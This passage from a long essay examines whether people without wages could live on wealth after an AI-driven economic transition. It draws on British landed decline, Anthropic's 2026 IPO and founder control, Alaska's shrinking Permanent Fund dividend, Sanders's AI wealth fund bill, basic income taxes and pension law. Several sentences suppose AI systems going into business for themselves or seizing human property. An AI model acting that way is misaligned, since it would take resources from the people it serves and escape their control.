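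Taxes came last, starting with the estate duty that Parliament introduced in 1894. Its top rate rose from 8% to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, rejected a budget with new land taxes in 1909, and in 1911 it lost the power to block laws outright. After the First World War, landowners sold on a large scale, often to their own tenants. Owner-farmers' share of the farmland in England and Wales rose from about a tenth in 1914 to more than a third in 1927. F. M. L. Thompson estimated in *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963) that a quarter of England changed hands in four years, though the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that this was much too high.

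Many of the families stayed rich. David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), describes how the smaller gentry suffered most, while a few magnates with coal or city land kept enormous fortunes. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015) used rare surnames to follow wealthy English families, landed or not, from 1858 to 2012. They estimate that the elasticity of children's wealth with respect to their parents' wealth is 0.70 to 0.75. On that estimate, a family with ten times the average wealth would have about five times the average after one generation, a little over three times after two, and about one and a half times after five.

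So the British case supports Millidge on dilution but not on how much it harms owners. The dilution was also slow, but faster growth could speed it up. Britain's economy grew by about 2% a year between 1780 and 1880, so it doubled roughly three times in the century before landowners lost their lead. If ownership turns over with growth rather than with time, an economy that doubled every five years would go through the same change in about 15 years. Most savers today are also much less wealthy than a duke. The owner of a fortune can lose 90% of it and stay comfortable, but someone living on a modest pension can't.

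### Who would the newcomers be?

Millidge's conclusion about humanity as a whole depends on AIs being able to own property, which no legal system allows today. Whatever an AI earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. While that holds, value moves from some people to others, such as founders, engineers and early investors. Humanity's share of the economy stays at 100%, even as the share held by someone like a retired bus driver shrinks toward zero.

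If AIs reliably did what their owners wanted, a second part of the argument would weaken as well. The landowner was at a disadvantage because the mill owner knew more and worked for himself. An investor whose AI knew as much as anyone and worked only for her would not have that problem. But rich investors might have far better AIs than poor investors, and small owners would then lose part of their share to large ones. Millidge wants people to prevent AIs from going into business for themselves and to keep control of long-term planning.

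His point about companies that grow without investors fits software better than AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. No company pays for that out of early profits, so Anthropic has to sell shares or borrow. That gives people with savings a way to invest, although the company decides when the public can do so.

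### Buying into AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market launch in history. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic had been worth around $20 billion as recently as 2024, so its value rose about 75-fold before most savers could buy a share. Early investors gained less than that per share, because the company kept issuing new shares to raise money. Another 75-fold rise would make Anthropic worth over $110 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. Savers with index funds did own a small stake indirectly, since Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic years before.

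Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for small investors, who could apply at the offer price (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). But it sold only about 5% of itself to the public, so small investors got at most about 1% of the company. They had to apply through one of six American brokers or an approved firm in one of 14 other countries, and one of the six brokers, Fidelity, reportedly required $25,000 in assets (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic permitirá a pequeños inversores de Estados Unidos y otros 14 países*). A typical family in the poorest quarter of Americans could not have met that requirement.

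Since the listing, anyone whose broker handles American shares can buy the stock. People who missed the offer price have to pay more, at least for now. In early December the stock stood 45% above that price, after dipping below $83, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

Index funds will soon buy Anthropic stock too, which answers part of Millidge's objection. Anthropic will join the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, on December 14 and the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 has a fast track that can admit a large new company after 15 trading days, and SpaceX, which listed in June, already makes up 4.86% of the index. An analyst at JPMorgan expects funds to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic stock when Anthropic joins the index, according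 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026). That is still less than 1% of the company.

OpenAI remains private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company has put off its listing until the first half of 2027 and meanwhile wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, but too few investors were interested. Most savers can own a part of OpenAI only through companies that hold its shares, such as Microsoft.

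An index fund can therefore buy into new companies once they list, at the market price, but it misses their earlier growth. How much owners would lose this way depends on how long the winners of a Transition stayed private, and a company with plenty of rich backers can stay private indefinitely.

### Shares without control

Direct ownership of shares ranks highest on Trammell and Ho's scale of control, but the shares that Anthropic sold to the public carry little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to any profit. A company set up by the seven founders holds that share. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Ordinary buyers get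 one vote per share.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast the special share's votes. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

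The founders' ownership can shrink without weakening their control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his shares in the offering, but his part of the company's ordinary voting stock fell from 3.6% to 3.2%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of that fall was dilution from the issue of new shares. It didn't make him poorer, because the buyers paid the company for those shares. The founders also kept control, because the 50.1% stays the same however many shares the company issues. Each new issue does slightly reduce outside shareholders' say.

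Anthropic defends the arrangement as a way to protect its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' profits. That could help people who own no shares, but it also means that a saver who relies on the company for her living depends on the judgment of a few people she can't remove. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends either. She would therefore have to sell some of her shares each year to buy food, and her stake would shrink faster than the founders'.

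### What a smaller share costs

Day to day, losing influence would matter less to most households than the growth in what their shares could buy. Housing is the main exception, because richer bidders could price a household out of its home during a boom.

Owners' political influence also affects whether their shares stay safe. British landowners kept taxes on their estates low while they dominated the country's wealth and its parliament. After they had lost their lead in wealth, governments that answered to a much larger electorate imposed heavy taxes. Owners whose share of the economy has dwindled have less money to spend on lawyers, lobbying and elections, and governments have less to fear from offending them. Even if dilution harmed no one's standard of living, it could make it easier for a later government to take what was left.

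## Would a public wealth fund keep paying its citizens?

Most households own too little to keep up with a fast-growing economy, and they can rarely buy into new companies early. A state could address both problems through a public wealth fund, which collects oil money, taxes or company shares, invests across many companies and pays out part of the return to citizens.

A state corporation or the central bank usually manages the fund. A payout rule limits annual withdrawals, commonly to 3% to 5% of the fund's value. A diversified fund tends to earn about that much after inflation, so it can keep paying without shrinking. The money can go to individuals in equal checks, to the government's budget, or to both.

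A citizen doesn't own a piece of the fund the way a saver owns shares, so she has nothing to sell if the state stops paying her. She can sue if a law entitles her to the payment, and she can vote for politicians who promise to restore it, both of which Alaskans have tried.

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1969 Alaska auctioned oil drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, and spent the money within a few years. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of the oil income for later generations before politicians could waste it. In 1976 voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that created the Permanent Fund and requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income to go into it. The state may invest this principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The fund's investment income is much less protected, because the amendment sends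 it to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law."

Alaska's legislature created the dividend by ordinary law. Its first version, in 1980, paid more to people who had lived in the state longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for treating residents unequally. Later that year the state paid $1,000 to every eligible resident. Under the formula that followed, the fund's managers add up its net income over five years, take 21% of the total and set aside half for dividends. If the fund earned $5 billion a year for five years, about $2.6 billion would go to dividends, or $4,200 for each of 625,000 recipients.

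Hammond hoped that people who received checks would defend the fund, and for a long time they did. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, and more than 80% said no.

Oil prices then collapsed in 2014, and the state ran large deficits. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $696 million. An override needed the votes of three quarters of the 60 legislators, and the legislature never held one. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the legislature had intended. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker maintained that the state had to pay less then to be able to pay dividends later.

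State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court (*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, 2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to commit revenue to a particular purpose in advance, so that every program's funding has to be justified each year. Wielechowski argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" in the 1976 amendment exempted the fund's income, so the dividend money should be transferred automatically, without any governor being able to stop it. The court held that the amendment committed mineral revenue to the fund but did not let anyone commit the fund's income in advance. The judges found no sign that voters or legislators in 1976 had intended such an exemption, which would surely have caused a public debate.

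The court concluded that without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." It had already ruled in 2006 that a governor could veto bonus payments to elderly Alaskans even though a statute required them.

The ruling also left the dividend easier to cut than to raise, because a governor can reduce the amount the legislature approves but can't add to it.

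### A larger fund and a smaller check

The Alaska Permanent Fund grew from about $53 billion in mid-2016 to $91.9 billion in mid-2026 (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). Over ten years it earned more than any other fund in a survey of 14 American sovereign wealth funds (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *Alaska Permanent Fund Recognized as Top Long-Term Performer in Third-Party Review*, 2026). But the dividend was $2,072 in 2015, the last year before the veto, and prices have risen by more than a third since then. In 2026 it was $1,000, plus $200 of "energy relief" (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

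The old formula is still in Alaska's statutes, so it is possible to compare what it would have paid with what people got.

| Year | Paid per person | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | about twice as much |
| 2017 | $1,100 | more than $2,300 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | about $3,900 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,900 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,900 |

The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The formula amounts for 2023 and 2025 come from Governor Mike Dunleavy's proposed budgets, as reported in the Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend* and Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*. The 2026 estimate comes from *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026). Keithley campaigns against the cuts, but the state House was debating a similar figure, about $3,800, that spring.

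The largest recent payment was in 2022, when oil prices were high and the state paid each recipient $3,284, including $662 of energy relief. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025) shows that half of the money withdrawn from the fund that year went to dividends, compared with 22% in 2020 and 25% in 2024. The 2025 dividend cost $685 million, or 18% of the roughly $3.8 billion withdrawn.

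The rest pays for public services. Alaska News reports that the fund now supplies about two thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely. Paying the formula amount in 2026 would have cost $2.37 billion, but the legislature approved $674 million, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The $1.7 billion difference is more than the state education department's budget, which the Chilkat Valley News puts at $1.4 billion.

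Alaska's legislators had reasons for cutting the dividend. KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports that Bert Stedman, who co-chairs the Senate Finance Committee, asked whether parents wanted a school for their children or large dividend checks. The Senate president, Gary Stevens, argued that without the fund's money Alaskans would have to pay a state income tax or sales tax, neither of which Alaska has. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that three minority Republicans joined the House majority to remove a $3,800 dividend, which would have used up about half of the state's main savings. The House settled on $1,500, and the Senate then cut that to $1,000.

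Cutting the dividend takes a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. In 2026 the cut was $2,700 per person, or $10,800 for a family of four. That is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income and about 2% of a $500,000 one. An income tax that raised the same money would have cost the poorer family much less. The economist Matthew Berman, whom Keithley quotes, calls the cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed." Legislators who wanted to spare both schools and high earners had one large expense left to cut, the dividend, which the poorest Alaskans relied on most.

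Voting has not restored the formula either. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, and he put them in all eight of his budgets, according to the Juneau Independent. The legislature never paid them in full. Elections still seem to have some effect. The Chilkat Valley News notes that dividends have been larger in election years since 2020, although the 2020 check was smaller than the 2021 check, and the large 2022 payment also followed a jump in oil prices.

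Alaska's constitution stops legislators from spending the fund's principal but doesn't require them to protect it from inflation. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reported that the state had moved none of the earnings into the principal for two years in a row, leaving them in a part of the fund that legislators can spend. The budget legislators passed in 2026 does move $1.49 billion into the principal.

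If Alaska withdrew 5% of the fund each year and gave all of it to residents, each would get about $6,200. That would help a poor family a lot, but it is less than a fifth of the roughly $35,000 per person that American wages now provide. To pay it, Alaska would have to find another way to fund its schools, police and courts.

### Norway and Nauru

Norway's fund is about 20 times the size of Alaska's. At the end of 2025 it held around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The finance ministry owns it on the people's behalf, and a division of the central bank invests it. The state puts its net oil income into the fund, and parliament takes money out only to fill the gap between the government's other income and its spending. Under a guideline from 2001, the gap should average no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first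 estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

Norway's fund pays citizens no dividend. It covers about a quarter of the state budget, which helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. Nearly every voter uses something the fund pays for, so the payout is harder to single out for cuts. The spending guideline has no constitutional protection. It has lasted because the main parties accept it, and it lets the government spend more in bad years, as it did in 2020 to get through the pandemic.

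Norway offers only limited reassurance to non-producers, though, because its government still collects most of its revenue from people who work and the companies that employ them. Nobody has seen whether the parties would keep to the guideline for the benefit of people whose work and taxes they didn't need.

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, lost most of the capital it had saved. After independence in 1968, it earned a fortune exporting phosphate, which is used in fertilizer, and put much of the money into trusts meant to support the islanders and the owners of the mined land after the phosphate ran out. By a common estimate, the trusts were worth A$1.3 billion in 1991, or about A$130,000 per person. Only about A$138 million was left in 2002.

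The trustees bought hotels and office towers around the Pacific, lost money to fraud and helped finance a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. Governments also covered their deficits by borrowing against the trusts' property. In 2004 receivers for a lender, a General Electric subsidiary, took over the main buildings, including a tower in Melbourne. Landowners with money in the trusts had legal claims, but the trusts could no longer pay them.

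In 2015 Nauru set up a new trust fund with Australia, Taiwan and the Asian Development Bank. The outside contributors sit on its governing committee, and the money is supposed to stay invested until 2033. A small state can let foreign governments help restrain its use of a fund. A large state with most of the world's AI companies would have trouble finding anyone strong enough to restrain it.

### The American proposals of 2026

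OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give even people without investments a stake in AI's growth, but the expected donations come to only 1% to 5% of each company. Anthropic has also suggested national funds, partly as a way to influence how AI companies behave.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18. The bill would give the public half of every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI. Its definition of AI covers models, data centers, chips and advanced robots. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

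Each company would pay this one-time tax in newly issued stock. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving the existing owners with half the company. The tax would apply to every class of stock, so founders couldn't keep all the special voting shares.

Sanders's bill deals with dilution better than an index fund does. Whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, so the public's stake would stay at half. The tax would apply to new AI companies once their sales passed $200 million, long before most of them listed on a stock exchange.

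This protection makes it more expensive for companies to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it the fund's, and sells $10 billion of new stock. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund must hold half, or $55 billion. The fund gains $5 billion for free, at the expense of the other existing owners. They would rather the company borrow instead or invest less, which matters for AI companies because they currently depend on raising enormous sums. The threshold also creates a problem, because a founder whose company has $199 million in annual sales would lose half the company by growing a little.

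Supporters argue that the public is owed shares in AI companies because the companies built their products from books, pictures, conversations and computer code that millions of people created, and mostly took this material without paying. Sanders also points out that the government wouldn't have to spend anything to get the shares, so taxpayers wouldn't lose money if the share price fell. But recipients would lose income, since the payout depends on the fund's value.

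Critics of Sanders's plan, such as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, answer that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The investors and engineers who would give up half their shares also contributed more to AI than most of the people who would receive them. Congress would probably have to defend the tax in court. Roll Call wrote in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (June 2026) that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill.

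### What each American would get

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 50% stake in the companies covered would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million residents. With a 5% stake and the same payout rate, each resident would get about $103 a year.

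A 5% stake in only the leading developers would pay even less. At Anthropic's listing price and the valuation OpenAI is seeking, 5% of both companies would be worth about $138 billion, and a 5% payout would be $20 per person.

To replace American wages, the fund would have to pay about $35,000 per person a year. If it owned half of the companies, their total value would need to rise 34-fold, from $14 trillion to about $480 trillion, more than four times the world's annual output. If it owned 5%, their value would need to rise 340-fold. Such growth is conceivable in a Transition, when a few companies might do most of the world's work. If their value doubled every year, the larger fund could replace wages in a little over five years and the smaller one in between eight and nine. The larger fund would pay enough to live on well before that, particularly if goods became cheaper. But a family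 that lost its wages early would have to get by on $1,000 per person a year until then.

Sanders's bill wouldn't entitle anyone to payments from the fund. It "authorizes" spending 5% of the fund's value each year, which in American budget law means that Congress may later provide the money in a separate law, or decline to. Congress could spend it on direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment, in any proportions. Even in Alaska, where the dividend has a formula and a long record of payment, legislators set both aside when the budget got tight.

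The source of the cash is also unclear. No payout could require the fund to sell shares, so it would have to rely mainly on dividends. Large American companies typically pay out a little over 1% of their value a year, and Anthropic plans to pay nothing. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. The fund could vote for higher dividends, but a company that paid 5% of its value to the public would have to pay the same amount to its private shareholders, leaving less to invest.

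Congress could write a better law, with a fixed share for each citizen and automatic payment, but a later Congress could repeal it. Only a constitutional amendment would be safe from repeal by an ordinary majority, and adopting one takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and ratification by three quarters of the states.

### When the regulator owns the company

The fund would belong to the same government that regulates AI, buys it for the military and prosecutes companies that break the law. DeHaven doubts that a government with so many roles could stay neutral toward companies it partly owned. If regulators stopped the release of a dangerous model and the companies in Sanders's fund lost a fifth of their value, a year's payout would fall by $70 billion, or about $200 per person. Voters who lived on those payments might want the model released.

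Sanders's bill would place a seven-member commission between politicians and companies. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares, place representatives on company boards and promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The bill doesn't list maximizing payments to citizens among these goals, and it lets the representatives act against a company's financial interests. People who depend on the payments have less reason to welcome this than people worried about unsafe AI.

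Under the bill, the president could fire commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 despite the same protection, and his administration argued in court that such limits are unconstitutional. *An End to AI Competition*, an article from the conservative-leaning American Action Forum, warns of another problem. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but representatives with identical goals would sit on all the companies' boards and might vote alike without any agreement.

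The Trump administration already owns parts of several companies, although Congress has never passed a law creating a national fund. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan one, with the stated aims of lowering taxes on families and small businesses and strengthening the country's economic security. DeHaven notes that a president can't create such a fund by executive order. The administration negotiated stakes company by company instead.

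On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the head of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his past investments in China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion, money that the government had already awarded it under earlier programs. Tan kept his job. Trump boasted that the country had paid nothing for the shares and wrote, "I will make deals like that for our Country all day long." The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which limits its influence as a shareholder. But the sequence shows how much pressure an administration can put on a company before owning any of its shares.

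The Defense Department is both an owner and a customer of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of the company's stock, which made it the largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, at nearly twice the market price at the time, and agreed to ensure that customers bought all the magnets from a planned factory. The government therefore gains as a shareholder from the high prices it supports, while competitors without such a deal have to sell at the market price.

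The US government has power over US Steel but no right to its profits. It let a Japanese company, Nippon Steel, buy the firm in June 2025 on the condition that the government receive a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants. In September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary objected. The plant's workers may well be grateful, but a president could also use such a veto to reward friends or punish a state that voted against him.

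None of these holdings gives an individual American a claim. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, the golden share can't earn any, and any money from the other stakes goes to the government. Supporters of public ownership can reasonably reply that this is a reason to create a proper fund with published votes and rules, as Sanders's bill would require, instead of leaving the president to make deals on his own.

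Norway avoids most of the conflict by investing its fund only abroad and by limiting it to 10% of the voting shares in almost any company. So apart from the oil industry, the state rarely has to regulate a business whose profits it relies on. An American AI fund couldn't follow that example, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

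## How safe is an income or a compute allowance granted by the state?

A public wealth fund at least owns assets. If Alaska's legislature pays a small dividend one year, the fund still has its shares and buildings, and voters can demand more the next year. A universal basic income usually has no assets behind it, so the government has to collect new taxes for each payment.

A recipient of basic income has nothing to sell, borrow against or leave to her children. She has only a statute requiring officials to pay her. This has some advantages over owning shares. She can't pick the wrong company, new firms can't dilute her claim, and she gets the full amount from the first month. The usual objection to basic income, that people would work less, also loses its force once nobody needs their work. Even so, no country has adopted a permanent basic income.

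The safety of a state income depends a lot on what happens if politicians do nothing. Alaskans get a dividend only in years when legislators approve one. Social Security, the American federal pension scheme, pays out without an annual vote, so Congress has to pass a new law to cut it. But the scheme can't legally pay out more than it has. Its trustees projected in 2025 that the retirement fund would run out in 2033, when incoming taxes would cover 77% of benefits. If Congress did nothing until then, pensions would fall by almost a quarter.

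Paying each of 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. The federal government raised about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, more than four fifths of it from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. The Transition would reduce that revenue just as people began to need the payments, so governments would have to tax something else.

### Which taxes could pay for it

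Growiec and colleagues compare several ways to fund a basic income, along with universal basic capital, at different stages of automation. They assume that AI does what people want and doesn't seize their property. They also assume that workers and owners earn roughly what they contribute to output, and that each kind of wealth stays as unevenly spread as it is now unless a policy changes that. They work out the direction of the long-run effects but not their size.

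While some essential tasks still need people, inequality rises and then falls back toward its earlier level, even without new policy. After full automation, inequality depends almost entirely on who owns the computers, robots and other equipment. Each policy works in the same direction at both stages, but matters much more after full automation.

| Policy | Lasting effect on who owns capital | Lasting effect on income inequality |
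|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Basic income from a tax on capital or computing power | None | Lower |
| Basic income from selling permits to build computers and robots | None | Lower |
| Basic income from a tax on energy or land | None | Somewhat lower |
| Basic income from a tax on consumption | None | Somewhat lower |
| Basic income from a tax on AI use | None | None |

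A tax on AI use might at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital would, but in the model it raises less and less as AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks toward zero. The tax looks attractive because a few companies own the leading systems, but companies might avoid some of it by manipulating the price they charge for AI.

Under a plan by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, governments would limit how many robots and computers companies could build, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend." Companies would find this harder to dodge than a tax because they would pay before building anything.

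A basic income by itself reduces inequality by the measure Growiec and colleagues use, which compares each person's income with the average, although they claim it leaves inequality unchanged. If one person has $10,000 and another has $30,000, and both receive an extra $20,000, the second person goes from having three times as much as the first to having 1.7 times as much. Growiec and colleagues are right that the choice of tax determines how far the gap closes.

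A 100% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would give people the same incomes as equal ownership of all capital. But a small group would still own all the capital, and Growiec and colleagues expect these owners to have more reason to hide profits or move them abroad than they would if everyone owned capital. A country whose robots and AI belonged to foreigners would be worse off still, because much of the income would leave before reaching the country's own people.

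In the model, the government always pays what it has promised. Judging whether real governments would do so for people they didn't need takes historical and political evidence.

### States already pay people who don't work

The best evidence that taxpayers would support people whose work is no longer needed is that they already do. Social Security pays about 70 million Americans, mostly retired or disabled people whose work employers don't want or no longer get. Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that Americans who earn more than $100,000 pay about 20% of their income to old people. Few would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse. Patel thinks AIs might support humans for the same reason, as long as the tax was nowhere near 99%. The same argument would apply if a few people owned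 the AIs.

One reader of the essay objected that hardly any group has kept its political power after losing its economic power. The reader cited the European aristocracy, which in Britain kept its veto in the House of Lords for only about thirty years after losing its lead in wealth.

Pensioners have several advantages, some of which non-producers might lack. One is that they vote at high rates. About 75% of American citizens aged 65 or older voted in 2024, compared with about 48% of those under 25. Non-producers would be even better placed, because nearly every voter would be one. This helps only where elections still decide what a government does. China's government, which faces no competitive elections, pays retired farmers and other people outside the main workers' scheme an average of roughly 200 yuan a month, while retired city workers get more than 3,000. Part of the gap exists because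 city workers and their employers paid in much more, but farmers also had little means of pressing for a better deal.

Pensioners also have children who work, and who defend pensions because they would otherwise have to support their parents. Relatives have sometimes protected people who had no power of their own. In August 1941 Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of disabled patients in Germany after families and clergy protested, most famously the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen. Even then, doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. After the Transition, a non-producer's relatives would mostly be non-producers themselves.

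Governments have paid people who contributed almost nothing, although people often defend pensions on the grounds that pensioners paid for them. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security check in 1940, had paid $24.75 in taxes and collected $22,888.92 before she died at 100. A separate American program supports poor people who are old or disabled, including some who have never worked.

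The advantage of pensions that is hardest to replace is that nearly everyone expects to grow old. A worker who supports pensions is also looking after his own future. An owner of data centers would have little reason to expect ever to live on a basic income, though he might worry that his grandchildren would.

Congress has protected Social Security better than cash aid for poor families, which most voters didn't expect to need. Until 1996, poor families with children had a federal right to cash aid if they qualified. Congress replaced that right with a fixed payment to the states of about $16.5 billion a year, which has lost about half its value because Congress has never raised it for inflation. The old program reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in its last year, and the new one reaches about 20. Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975.

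Critics of the old welfare program mostly complained that mothers receiving it ought to work, and they couldn't say that of people for whom there were no jobs. And a basic income would go to everyone, as Social Security goes to nearly every old person. But the richest taxpayers would hardly notice if their own checks stopped, and after the Transition they would be paying for nearly all the other checks.

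### The pension that Ephram Nestor lost

American pensioners have less legal protection than many of them think. Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. According to the Cato Institute, he paid Social Security taxes from the program's beginning until he retired in 1955, and then received $55.60 a month. A 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported for certain reasons, including past Communist Party membership. The government deported Nestor in July 1956 and stopped his pension soon afterward, though his wife stayed in the United States.

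In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against Nestor, who argued that he had earned his Social Security pension and that it was his property. The majority reasoned that a private annuity is based on the premiums the buyer paid, while a Social Security pension depends on the worker's record of earnings and not on how much tax he paid. The majority also thought that "accrued property rights" would keep Congress from adjusting the program as conditions changed. When Congress passed the original Social Security Act, it reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it.

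The judges did rule that Congress can't take away benefits in a way that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification. But they easily found a justification in this case. The majority reasoned that pensions help the American economy because old people spend the money, and a man in Bulgaria would spend it elsewhere. It made no difference whether Congress had actually considered this.

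A recipient of basic income would have an even weaker case than Nestor, because she would not have had to work or pay tax to qualify. Congress could cut everyone's payment, or exclude a particular group, if government lawyers could offer a plausible reason. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give a welfare recipient a hearing before it stops her payments, which protects her against careless officials but not against Congress repealing the program.

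German courts offer more protection. Since 1980, the Federal Constitutional Court has treated pensions that people earned through contributions as property. In 2010 it also ruled that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which parliament can't amend away, gives everyone in need a right to a minimum standard of living. A person in Germany who produced nothing would therefore have a claim to that minimum regardless of past work, but she would still depend on the government to obey the court.

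Congress has rarely used the power that the Nestor ruling confirmed. When President Reagan proposed steep cuts for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in May 1981 to condemn cuts of that kind. Senators' fear of losing their seats protected pensioners without a court having to step in.

### What oil states do for people they don't need

Oil states are the closest existing parallel to a state that gets most of its revenue from AI. Economists and political scientists disagree about how oil states treat their people.

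Most of the statistical studies that Eibl and Hertog (2023) review in *From Rents to Welfare* link oil and mineral income to worse outcomes, such as lower spending on health and schools or more deaths among young children. Many of these studies compare countries with the same output per person, which makes oil states look worse than they are. A poor farming country that strikes oil can reach the output of a much richer country in a few years, but building hospitals and training teachers takes decades. A few studies avoid this problem by comparing countries that were similar before the oil money came in, and they find that resources improve people's lives on average.

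Eibl and Hertog argue that both results average very different cases, and that rulers become generous when an organized movement threatens to overthrow them. Oman began exporting oil in the 1960s, but Sultan Said spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defense, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated its people. By 1970 Marxist rebels controlled much of the south, and a second group was attacking towns in the north. The sultan's son Qaboos, with British help, overthrew his father that July and started building schools and clinics within days. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. The oil money was enough for Qaboos to increase military spending too.

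To see if this held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog used experts' ratings of how seriously mass movements threatened each government, and compared threatened countries with similar ones that were not threatened. In oil states where a movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without such a threat, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement where rebels wanted to break away from the country, or where a threatened government had no oil money.

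Rebellions don't happen at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. But if Eibl and Hertog are right, the finding is discouraging for non-producers. They argue that rulers buy peace partly because repression can fail, for example when soldiers change sides, and automated police would not change sides. More hopefully, they argue that welfare programs tend to survive once they exist, because taking them away gives people a reason to unite against the government. But this again assumes that the government has something to fear from united opposition.

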